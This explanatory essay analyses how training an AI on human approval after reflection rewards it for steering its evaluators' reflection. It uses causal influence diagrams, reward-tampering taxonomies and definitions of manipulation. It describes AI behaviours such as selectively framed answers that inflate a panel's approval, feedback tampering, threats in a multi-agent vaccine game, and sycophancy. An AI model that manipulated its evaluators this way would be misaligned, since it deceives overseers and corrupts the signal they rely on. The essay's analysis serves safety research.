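# Incentives for an AI system to shape the human reflection that scores its outputs

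## How post-reflection approval works as a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its answers and adjusting the system so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is called the reward. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often compute the reward by checking the answer. Questions in ethics and philosophy have no answer key, so one proposal is to base the reward on the judgment of people who have had time to think. They receive the AI's answer, do related reading and discuss it, perhaps for days, and the AI is rewarded if they approve of the answer at the end. Their verdict is called post-reflection approval, and the evaluator is the person, panel or model whose verdict becomes the reward.

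However, the evaluator uses the AI's text when reflecting. The AI can win approval through good reasoning or through steering, which means raising approval by influencing how the evaluator reflects, without improving the reasoning. A training process that records only the verdict rewards both.

### Why use approval at all

Reinforcement learning has made its clearest recent gains where a program can check the result. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives mathematical proofs and executable code as examples. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that automatic checking fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks. Both works favour rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric still relies on human judgment, but at an earlier stage, because somebody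 has to decide what makes a moral argument good, for example.

Ethics is an extreme case even among hard-to-check subjects. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares it with forecasting. Nobody in 2025 can grade a forecast about 2027, but people can grade older or shorter-term forecasts and use the results to learn who forecasts well. Ethical judgments never get that kind of feedback. Philosophers sometimes come to agree, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

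Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. He doubts that there is one correct way to extend existing moral practice to that case. People may still care a good deal about how an AI extends it, because they want it done in a way they would recognise as their own. On that view, what people would endorse after reflection is close to the target itself. Someone who believes in moral facts also has a reason to want that endorsement, but as fallible evidence about those facts.

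A second argument for approval is that judging work is easier than producing it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog observes that a reader can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy without being able to write at his level. He proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of whether they agree with the conclusions, and that developers modify the AIs to score better. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. Carlsmith also wants to make use of the fact that judging is easier, and lists evaluation by the best human judges among the signals worth training on.

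The Parfit example may not extend far, though, because nobody produced his books by generating thousands of drafts and keeping whatever his readers liked. Readers may be good at recognising quality, but much worse at it when the work has been selected for their approval. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised this worry, writing that human evaluations do not look safe under superhuman optimisation.

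### Why wait for reflection

Most feedback on language models is quick. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, this was one of several changes that may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

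A person who rates an answer in ten seconds can judge little beyond its tone and whether it agrees with what she already thinks. Given a week, she can look up the studies it cites and read someone who holds the opposite view. A colleague may raise an objection she missed. The effect of flattery should wear off, and she has a real chance of discovering a false claim.

Another reason to collect approval after reflection is that people often have no settled preference about an unfamiliar case until something makes them form one. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) argue that prompting people to reflect yields better-defined preferences. They draw on consumer research and on deliberative polling, in which members of the public discuss an issue before answering survey questions. A quick rating of an essay on pig experiments may record a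 preference that the rater would not have recognised a day later. But if people form their views while they reflect, whatever they read during that time can help to form those views, and the AI's answer is the only thing every evaluator is certain to read.

### The training loop

Suppose a developer trains a model on moral questions and appoints a panel to judge its answers. The panel and all the figures for it are invented. One round of training goes as follows.

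The developer asks the model whether researchers may use pigs in medical experiments. The trained model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer. $\pi(a \mid q)$ denotes the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$. The training program samples one answer from those probabilities, such as a four-page argument.

Panel members spend a week reading the argument, consulting other sources and debating with each other. They may also question the model, whose replies add to the four pages it has already supplied to its judges. The reward $r$ is 1 if the panel approves the answer at the end of the week and 0 if it does not.

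The learning algorithm then changes the policy. It makes answers that scored above average a little more probable and answers that scored below average a little less so, and the next round begins with the altered policy. Over many rounds the algorithm pushes up the expected reward,

$$E_{a \sim \pi}\,[\,r(q,a)\,],$$

which with rewards of 0 and 1 is just the share of answers that the panel approves. The formula has no term for why the panel approved. If a member changed her mind because she found an argument sound, and another because she never came across the main objection to it, the two votes count alike.

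This is a slow variant of a standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose roots Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In the standard method people usually compare two answers and pick the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the method into two parts. Developers first fit a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human verdicts and used to score answers in their place. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer $a_1$ to answer $a_2$ with probability

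$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a_1)-r(a_2))}},$$

so a wider gap in score means a more lopsided choice. Developers then train the policy against the predicted scores. They commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with, which limits how far the search for a high score can carry it.

A panel that spends a week on each answer would deliver about fifty verdicts a year, but reinforcement learning uses thousands of answers. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that experts generally have too little time to provide feedback at the scale that training normally demands. So the panel would judge a sample, and a reward model would extrapolate to the rest.

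Substituting a reward model for the panel adds errors, because the model can mispredict the panel, and it doesn't remove the panel's own errors. If selective presentation earns the panel's approval, a reward model that predicts the panel accurately will give it a high score thousands of times a day. During training, developers can ask the panel to judge new answers from the changed policy, which corrects mispredictions but not errors that the panel would repeat.

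### Considered judgment, the ideal behind the verdict

The week of reading and discussion is meant to bring the panel close to its considered judgment, meaning what its members would conclude after thinking the question through under good conditions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to say exactly what that could mean in *implementing our considered judgment*. He imagines being given a question Q and a few days to answer it, during which he may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to people. He can also ask an oracle any other question Q′, and it immediately returns his considered judgment about Q′, which is whatever he would have answered had he gone through the same few days starting from Q′.

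The definition is circular, so Christiano resolves it with a fixed point. Let J be a function that returns an answer to every question, and let R[J] be the function that returns the answers he would reach after his few days of reflection if J were his oracle. He can consult J as often as he likes, so R[J] should be at least as good as J. If J = R[J], further reflection changes none of the answers, and J represents his considered judgment. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one such J exists, provided that its answers can be partly random.

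For example, to find out whether White wins from some chess position, Christiano would ask the oracle about each position White can reach in one move, and answer yes if any of them is a win. The oracle's answers are based on the same procedure applied one move later, and so on until checkmate. The final answer can be perfect even though no one in the process looks more than one move ahead.

In 2016 Christiano named a tidier recursive version HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A man called Hugh has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates what Hugh would say if he had access to the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. No single Hugh works for long, and the depth comes from passing out sub-questions, as in a vast bureaucracy. Whether HCH would match one person thinking for years depends on whether hard questions split into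 pieces that a person can handle in a short sitting, and moral questions may not split so neatly. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise specification he had of a person's enlightened judgment, and said that it had plenty of problems.

Some of these problems bear directly on steering. Christiano notes in *implementing our considered judgment* that someone with the oracle could search every possible answer and might find one that is "very persuasive without being accurate". He also imagines an answer V, a kind of virus, that makes anyone who reads it answer V to whatever they were asked. V would be a fixed point too. He thought such an extreme case unlikely and expected enough scrutiny to catch failures of this sort. Still, the possibility arises in the definition of the ideal, before anyone has trained a model.

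The loop with the panel is a real process that approximates this ideal, and two of Christiano's variants show how much the process and the ideal can differ. In one, an AI maximises the score that HCH would give its output. In the other, the AI maximises the evaluation of an actual human who has consulted that same AI. He thought the first AI was much more likely to act well, but nobody can train it by conventional means because nobody can produce HCH's scores. Developers can collect the evaluation of a human who has consulted the AI, which is roughly what the panel supplies. He also thought that a more guarded human limits what the system can accomplish but makes it more likely to reflect what the human wants.

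The missing scores also make the approximation hard to test. Researchers can compare the panel's verdict with a careful unaided one when people can settle the question in an afternoon. No such reference exists for questions that would take years, so researchers have to assume that agreement on the short questions extends to the long ones.

Blair and colleagues built a system that comes close to the reflective half of the loop. Participants commented on examples of an AI agent's behaviour. The researchers used a language model, GPT-3.5, to guess which features each participant was relying on, suggest others, and prompt a response. The whole conversation then served as instructions for a language model used as that person's individual reward model. Twenty-one people judged whether an agent picking apples on a grid behaved respectfully, and nine judged dilemmas about a self-driving car. Each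 participant afterwards labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested the reward models on scenarios from that set. Adding the dialogue raised accuracy from 59 to 68 per cent in the apple study and from 53 to 65 per cent in the car study. The car estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval for the gain running from 4 to 27 points.

In interviews, some participants in the apple study described revising their idea of respect after seeing the model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues count this as successful reflection, and they may well be right. But participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, so a reward model given the dialogue was predicting views that the dialogue had helped to shape. The study's design cannot distinguish suggestions that brought out what someone already valued from suggestions that replaced it with a new idea. GPT-3.5 had no incentive to shape participants'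 views, because it was not rewarded for the verdicts they reached, but the model in the panel's loop is rewarded for people's verdicts.

### Two ways to score higher

Suppose the invented panel approves 60 per cent of the model's ordinary answers on pig experiments, which are competent but a little flat. It approves 65 per cent of the answers that reason better, which state the strongest case on each side and show where the conclusion depends on a contestable premise. It approves 75 per cent of the answers that are selectively framed. Each sentence in these answers is true, but they dwell on patients whom a treatment saved and pass quickly over the experiments that led nowhere, so the panel spends most of its week on the considerations that favour the conclusion.

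| Kind of answer | Approval after a week |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% |
| Better-reasoned | 65% |
| Selectively framed | 75% |

Assume also that under good conditions the panel's members would prefer the better-reasoned answers to the selectively framed ones. The reward then matches their considered judgment in ranking better-reasoned answers above ordinary ones, but errs in ranking selectively framed answers highest. Reflection still has some value, since a panel that voted after ten seconds might have missed the better reasoning.

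If the policy starts with ordinary answers and shifts ten in every hundred to better-reasoned ones, expected approval rises from 60 to 60.5 per cent. The same shift to selectively framed answers raises it to 61.5 per cent, three times the gain. The larger difference is also far easier to detect in noisy verdicts. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, comparing better-reasoned answers with ordinary ones would take about 1,470 verdicts on each kind, while comparing selectively framed answers with ordinary ones would take about 150.

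Both routes lead to higher approval, but the developer wants only one of them. Which one training favours depends partly on how the model answers at the start, because a learning algorithm can only reinforce kinds of answer that the policy sometimes produces. It does not test whether a difference in approval is statistically significant. If this model hardly ever frames its case selectively at the start, the 75 per cent may never affect what it learns.

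## What a causal diagram shows about the incentive

In the invented example, the panel approves 75 per cent of selectively framed answers on pig experiments and 60 per cent of ordinary ones. These percentages don't show what produces the 15-point difference. Researchers use causal influence diagrams to trace the routes by which an AI's output affects its reward. These diagrams are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards, with arrows showing what affects what.

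### The parts of a diagram

Decision analysts have traditionally used influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system behaves if training makes it good at maximising a given objective. The agent in such a diagram is the person or trained model that makes the decision.

A diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for something the agent chooses, a chance node for any other event or condition, and a utility node for the score the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node means direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent can use the source node's value when it decides. The arrows cannot form a loop.

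*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both affect students' test results, which are the utility. Illness also affects attendance, but no arrow runs from the lecturer's decision to illness.

Each arrow into a chance or utility node belongs to an equation. In the lecture example,

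$$\text{attendance} = f(\text{online},\ \text{illness},\ \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random term covering everything the diagram omits, such as the weather. Every chance and utility node has a function of this kind, with a random term independent of the others. The decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, and that function is the policy.

Once the policy is in place, we can compute the expected score. We can also compute what would have happened if some variable had been different, by replacing its function with a fixed value and recalculating everything downstream with the same random terms. For example, we can calculate how the same students, in the same weather, would have done if the lecture had been online.

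### The loop as a diagram

One round of the panel's loop makes a short diagram. The model's answer $A$ is the decision, and the question is the information available to it. The answer affects the panel's reflection $F$, meaning everything the members read, discuss and think during the week and the state of mind in which they finish it. Reflection determines the verdict $V$, and the verdict determines the reward $R$:

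$$A \rightarrow F \rightarrow V \rightarrow R.$$

Two more chance nodes have arrows into reflection: the views members held before the week began, and the other literature they can consult. No arrow runs from the answer to either one.

No arrow runs directly from the answer to the verdict, because the members can only judge an answer by reading it and thinking about it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, note that human feedback in general works this way: people have to see an output before they can rate it, so the output can influence them first. This is true even of a single exchange, but they expect the effect to be stronger in longer interactions, and the panel has a week in which it can question the model.

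Forecasts, by contrast, can be scored without anyone reading them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses a question-answering system that is rewarded when its prediction is correct. If investors trust the system and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, they may pull out and cause the bankruptcy. The prediction then affects the reward by changing what happens to the company. A developer can remove that path by rewarding only predictions that nobody has read, since they can still be checked against what happens to the company. The developer of the panel's loop can't do this, because the panel has to read an answer to judge it.

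### The definition and its graphical test

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its reward by way of its effect on that variable. To make this exact, Everitt and colleagues compare two expected scores. Let $U$ be the agent's total utility, $c$ the information it has when it decides, and $\pi^*$ a policy that achieves the highest possible expected utility. The first score is the ordinary one, $E_{\pi^*}[U \mid c]$. For the second, the agent makes the same decision as before, but the variable $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. The resulting utility is $U_{X_d}$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some $d$ gives

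$$E_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid c\,] \neq E_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid c\,].$$

To do the calculation, one first works out what $X$ would have been under $d$, then inserts that value into a model in which everything else follows from the agent's real decision. Any change in the score must therefore come from the decision's effect on $X$. Statisticians call this a natural indirect effect and use it, for example, to estimate how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure.

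A causal diagram is often enough to rule out the incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

Half of the proof is short. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value under every decision. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, then changing $X$ does not change the score. In both cases the two expected scores are equal.

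The other half is to show that whenever the path exists, some set of equations produces the incentive. Carey and colleagues construct a set in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and every other variable is zero. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and its score equals its choice, so it chooses 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the score falls from 1 to 0.

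The word "admits" therefore means that the incentive is compatible with the diagram. Whether a particular loop has it depends on the equations.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the diagram allows for an incentive to influence those opinions. They suggest that a more emotional user might be easier to predict, in which case posts that provoke strong feelings would raise the click rate. The panel's reflection, like the user's opinions, lies between the system's output and its reward. This remains true if the panel has an AI adviser or can inspect the model's internal workings, as Ward and colleagues point out for human evaluators generally.

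### Why the incentive needs a route

An older concept, value of control, omits the first part of the path. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could score higher by setting that variable as well as making its own decision. Decision analysts describe the value of control as what a person should pay a wizard for control of the variable.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an "intervention incentive" as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues, including Everitt, found that this definition overstated the incentives that shape what an agent does. Under it, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if none of the program's moves could cause this.

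The graphical tests differ accordingly. A variable passes the test for value of control if there is a path from it to the utility after deleting arrows from observations that cannot help the agent decide. In the recommendation diagram, every node except the decision passes, including the opinions the user held before seeing any posts.

Similarly, panel members who had always supported animal experiments would approve more answers defending those experiments, so the model would score higher if it could choose what members believed beforehand. But its answer arrives too late to change those beliefs. The answer can also have effects that don't raise the model's score, such as changing what members tell their friends after they vote.

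| Variable | Does the answer affect it? | Does it affect the reward? | Value of control possible? | Instrumental control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' views before the week | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Members' reflection during the week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What members tell friends after voting | Yes | No | No | No |

Value of control, the older concept, is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. The 2019 paper mentions a version of *Super Mario* in which certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code. A diagram of the game as its designers understood it would have no arrow from a player's moves to the program that computes the score. An analysis based on value of control would still have identified that program as something to protect. Similarly, if the panel sits again next month, its members' views "before the week" will partly result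 from answers they have already read.

### The pig experiment with reflection held fixed

We can do the calculation for the panel using only the invented approval rates. Let $\varepsilon$ be a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely. It represents everything else that could happen during the week, such as which book a member happens to open. Suppose an ordinary answer convinces the panel when $\varepsilon$ is at most 60, a better-reasoned answer when it is at most 65, and a selectively framed answer when it is at most 75. The panel approves if it is convinced, so these equations reproduce the invented rates of 60%, 65% and 75%.

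The optimal policy always gives a selectively framed answer and has an expected reward of 0.75. If the panel received that answer but reflected as it would have after reading an ordinary one, it would be convinced only when $\varepsilon$ is at most 60, and the expected reward would be 0.60. Because the two rewards differ, the model has an instrumental control incentive on the panel's reflection. The entire 15-point gain from framing comes from its effect on how the panel spent its week.

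Next, suppose the model cannot produce selectively framed answers. Its best policy is then to give better-reasoned answers, which earn an expected reward of 0.65. If the panel again reflects as it would have after an ordinary answer, the expected reward falls to 0.60, and this 5-point gain disappears too.

| Answer given | Approval with the reflection it produces | Approval with reflection as under an ordinary answer | Gain lost |
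|---|---|---|---|
| Better-reasoned | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| Selectively framed | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

The calculation shows that the model has an incentive to influence the panel's reflection, but not whether that influence is good. The incentive exists even when the model can gain approval only by reasoning better, because a good argument wins approval when readers follow it and find that it holds, and following an argument is part of reflection. A developer who removed all credit for effects on reflection, as a path-specific objective could, would also remove the reward for reasoning well.

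A more detailed diagram would not separate selective framing from better reasoning. Reflection could be split into two nodes, one for the objections the panel encounters and another for its assessment of the argument as stated. Selective framing raises approval mostly through the first node, by keeping objections out of sight. But a better-reasoned answer also affects that node, because it states the strongest objection itself, and a good reply to that objection may be what convinces the panel. The diagram would not show which changes to each node are improvements, so the developer would still have to decide that.

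Fairness researchers have faced a similar problem. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues discusses admissions at Berkeley, where men were admitted at a higher rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues imagine two universities that both base decisions on the applicant's choice of department. One does it to fill each department with the right number of students, the other to covertly alter the balance of men and women. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both, so they distinguish the universities by their objectives, which determine whether each has a reason to infer an applicant's gender. This method doesn't help with the panel, because selective framing and good reasoning both serve the same objective of winning approval.

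The result also depends on the diagram having no direct arrow from answer to verdict. Suppose the panel agreed in advance to count an automatic citation check towards its verdict, and 2 of the 5 points for better reasoning came from this check. Holding reflection fixed would then lower approval from 65 to 62 per cent, because the 2 points from the check would remain. The parts of an answer that a program can check may therefore earn reward without anyone reflecting on them. In moral philosophy, those parts are probably a small share of what makes an answer good.

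### Steering and the kinds of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) classifies the ways an agent can collect reward without doing what its user wants. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in how the reward is specified, without changing the process that computes it. In reward tampering, the agent changes that process, which it can do by altering the reward function, the feedback that trains the reward function, or the input that the reward function receives.

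One example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. It is meant to earn a point for each diamond in a goal area and lose one for each rock. In one version, two squares of the grid store the weights for rocks and diamonds, and the agent can flip a weight by stepping on its square. It scores highest if it tampers with the reward function by flipping the weight for rocks and fills the goal area with both rocks and diamonds.

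In another version, the agent has to learn the weights from people. It can ask an expert, who gives the correct ones, or a fool, who is happy with anything. The agent usually gets more reward by asking the fool, and so tampers with the feedback. Everitt and Hutter also describe an agent that tampers with its input by gluing a picture in front of its camera to make the task look finished.

Steering's place in this scheme depends on which part of the loop one treats as the reward function. If the developer trains a reward model on the panel's verdicts, the panel supplies feedback, and a verdict won by selective framing is misleading training data. Everitt and Hutter give several examples of such feedback tampering. In one they call hypothetical, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife, and then asks what the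 user would like. In another, which they call "possibly real", a social network gradually erodes a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes whatever it serves.

If the verdict itself is the reward, the panel is the reward function. A selectively framed answer that gives members a partial view of the evidence but leaves their standards alone resembles the picture in front of the camera, which tampers with the reward function's input. An answer that changes what members count as a good argument is closer to flipping the weight for rocks, which tampers with the reward function itself. A later journal version, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), sets out design principles against both kinds of tampering.

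One could also describe selective framing as gaming, because the panel already had too little time to find every objection and the model merely exploited that weakness. Gaming is much harder to distinguish from tampering when the evaluator is a person rather than a computer program, because a program's code either changes or stays the same, while people always change a little when they read something.

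Steering also differs from the grid example in that nobody has the correct weights for a question about pig experiments. The grid's designers know the correct weights, so they can tell the expert from the fool. On pig experiments, the same panel might act as the expert one week and the fool the next, and its verdicts would look the same.

But not every reason to influence people counts as tampering. Everitt and Hutter distinguish influence for control from influence for better information. If a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent gains by making it more informative. For example, a model that asks panel members which considerations matter to them, and uses their replies to write its answer, has some reason to seek clear replies. Reflection on the finished answer is different because it affects the reward without any further decision by the model.

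### When the evaluator is a second agent

The diagrams so far show the panel's verdict as an event that follows from what its members have read. But the members also make a decision and care about the outcome. A multi-agent influence diagram represents this by giving each agent its own decision and reward nodes.

In a talk, Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, used such diagrams to define a manipulation incentive. Let $D_M$ and $R_M$ be the manipulator's decision and reward, and $D_T$ and $R_T$ those of its target. The manipulator has a manipulation incentive over the target if the diagram contains two directed paths:

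$$D_M \rightarrow D_T \rightarrow R_M \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_M \rightarrow R_T.$$

The first path means that the manipulator can gain reward by influencing the target's decision. The second means that it can affect how well the target does. Either path may pass through other nodes.

In the panel's case, $D_M$ is the model's answer, $D_T$ is the verdict, and $R_M$ is the reward for approval. $R_T$ could be how closely the verdict matches the members' considered judgment. The answer affects the verdict and, through it, both rewards, so the model has a manipulation incentive in Ward's sense. But the second condition requires only an effect on the target, harmful or not. A better-reasoned answer that brings the verdict closer to the members' considered judgment satisfies both conditions, although few people would call it manipulation.

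*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes two teams making vaccines, each with a person and an AI assistant. Each person favours some mix of two vaccine types and states a preference, from which the assistants must infer what to make. An assistant can produce either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. To change what the other team's human says, one assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. That person does best to give in and withhold truthful feedback, so their own assistant learns the wrong reward.

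The threat and a sound argument both change what people say, and both fit the same pattern of arrows, even though the argument works by changing people's minds for good reasons and the threat changes no one's mind.

Ward and colleagues argue that an agent will try to manipulate someone's action if influencing the action is more valuable to the agent than observing what it would have been. In the vaccine game, they make observation more valuable by having the assistants assume that the two people want similar things. An assistant can then learn about its own reward from what the other team's human says, provided that it doesn't influence that person. A model rewarded for the panel's approval has no comparable reason to hold back, because learning what the panel would have concluded without its influence increases its reward only to the extent that it helps the model win approval.

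### Limits of the analysis

Instrumental control incentives are defined in terms of optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as a limit that systems approach as they become more capable. A model in training may be far from that limit, so an incentive in the diagram need not affect what it does. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and treats any effect of an incentive on behaviour as a separate matter that has to be measured.

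The diagram also has to be correct. The panel's diagram contains one decision, but a model that answers questions during the week makes many. Researchers can reduce these to one by assuming how the model will behave later, but the result then depends on that assumption.

Adding a reward model causes a more serious problem. The reward model scores an answer without anyone reflecting on it. The answer affects the predicted score, which is the reward. No path from the answer to the reward passes through the panel's reflection, so the test detects no instrumental control incentive there. Yet an accurate reward model still scores selectively framed answers highest, so the optimal policy is the same as before.

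Carey and colleagues anticipated this kind of failure, warning that the absence of an incentive on one variable is meaningful in practice only if no other variable is a proxy for it. Here the predicted score is a proxy for the reflection of people who read earlier answers. Everitt and colleagues (2021) raise the same difficulty for a recommender rewarded on predicted clicks, where the prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

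Finally, an arrow doesn't show how large an effect is. The diagram of the panel's loop would look the same if selective framing gained a hundredth of a point instead of 15 points. A path doesn't guarantee any effect, because the equations might cancel it out. The 2019 paper cites a theorem on causal graphs which implies that exact cancellation is very rare, and says it probably carries over to incentives. If so, an answer that people read before judging will almost always have some effect on its reward through their reflection, but that effect may be too small for training to detect. Measuring its size would take experiments with people who read carefully.

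## How an answer can steer careful reflection

Selective framing and better reasoning look the same in the causal diagram, so calling only one of them steering requires a definition of bad influence. Researchers have proposed several definitions, but they disagree even about everyday cases, such as emotional appeals or one-sided selections of true facts.

### Intentional and covert influence

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues proposed that an AI system manipulates someone if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change that person "intentionally and covertly". The words "as if" are meant to avoid claiming that AI systems have intentions.

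Suppose an answer about experiments on pigs opens with a child who survived because of a treatment tested on pigs, and spends a page on her parents' relief. This appeal is open, so by this definition it isn't manipulation, however strongly it affects the panel. Selective framing is harder to classify. Readers can inspect every sentence but can't see which experiments the answer leaves out, so the influence seems covert. Yet any four-page argument, even a good one, leaves out a great deal. And if the model said at the top that it would present only one side, the influence would no longer be covert, although the panel would read the same facts in the same order.

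Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be covert, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who are fully aware of what is happening. He also doubts that "as if" wording solves the problem of intentions. A system's behaviour as a whole might not fit any coherent set of incentives and still push people consistently in one direction. That could easily be true of the panel's model. If selective framing earns approval, training makes it more likely, whether or not anything in the model resembles a plan to influence people.

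A field experiment also suggests that covertness matters less than one might expect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered US voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same period, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The covert arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much.

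Much of that gap exists because the covert chatbot said less about the subject. The subject never came up for 40 per cent of the covert group, and the covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one. The open chatbot still shifted participants' views, even though they rated it as far more likely to be trying to persuade them.

One could instead measure a model's methods and their effects separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers count manipulative cues in the model's output as a proxy for harm in the process. They use changes in belief or behaviour, compared with people who only read fixed information cards, as a proxy for harm in the outcome. But sound arguments change beliefs too, so a change is harmful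 only if it is in a bad direction, and somebody has to judge which direction is bad.

### What people would endorse with full information

Tarsney calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to her choices. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about a question of that difficulty.

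The scoring method does not assume that the person reflecting on an answer understands everything she has seen or reasons well about it. That assumption would require someone to decide what good reasoning looks like, and an AI trained to match that decision would promote its developer's opinions.

For example, suppose a reader gives a 50 per cent chance to the claim that a line of pig experiments will lead to a useful treatment, and would give it 60 per cent under semi-ideal conditions. An answer that raises her estimate to 58 per cent brings her closer to 60, but one that raises it to 75 per cent is deceptive, even though it moves her in the right direction, because it leaves her 15 points away instead of 10.

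The definition handles true but selective evidence well. Tarsney mentions a car manufacturer that advertises its safety award without saying that a competitor won a safety award from a more credible organisation. The advertisement is true, but a buyer who knew about both awards would think less of the car.

Whether emotional rhetoric is manipulative depends on where it leads. A vivid description of a frightened pig might overwhelm a reader's judgment, or it might make her take seriously something she had overlooked. Kenton and colleagues (2021) define manipulation differently, counting the bypassing of someone's rational deliberation as one form of it. Tarsney objects that intuitions and rules of thumb can lead people to wise beliefs, and he prefers to judge influence by where it leads people.

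The two definitions therefore often disagree. The table assumes that in every case the model acts as if it were trying to influence the panel.

| Answer | Intentional and covert? | Misleading by Tarsney's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Open emotional appeal that leads away from the semi-ideal view | No | Yes |
| Open emotional appeal that leads towards it | No | No |
| One-sided facts, omissions hidden, leading away | Yes | Yes |
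| One-sided facts, omissions hidden, leading towards | Yes | No |
| One-sided facts, openly labelled as such, leading away | No | Yes |

An answer whose hidden omissions happen to lead the panel towards the right view passes Tarsney's test. This is a problem for a training reward, because the answer has still gained extra approval by steering the panel rather than by reasoning better. Training will then make such omissions more likely on questions where they lead the panel astray. Tarsney wanted a standard for regulating what AI systems say to people, and for that purpose it may well be enough to judge an answer by the view people reach.

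### When the answer helps to set the standard

Applying Tarsney's test requires knowing what people would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The panel has the AI's answer throughout its week of reading and discussion, so the answer can influence what the panel endorses, even though the week otherwise seems to approximate those conditions reasonably well.

Let $b_0$ be the probability that the panel gives a claim before reading answer $a$, let $b(a)$ be the probability it gives after a week of reflection on that answer, and let $s$ be the semi-ideal one. The answer is deceptive if

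$$|b(a)-s| > |b_0-s|.$$

If the developer uses the panel's final view as the best available estimate of $s$, then $s=b(a)$ and the left side is zero. Every answer then passes, even a misleading one, because each is compared with the view it helped to produce.

Tarsney's procedure avoids this by having researchers separately record what people believe at the start, what they believe after reading the AI's output, and what they endorse under the closest feasible approximation of semi-ideal conditions. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and calls it unrealistic at scale.

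Even with unlimited money, someone would have to choose and order the comparison panel's reading, because no one can read everything relevant to animal experiments in a week. If another AI does this, that AI can influence the standard. If panel members find their own material, the standard depends partly on what they happen to read first. Since Tarsney doesn't require people to reason well, a bad argument that most readers find convincing could also shape the semi-ideal view.

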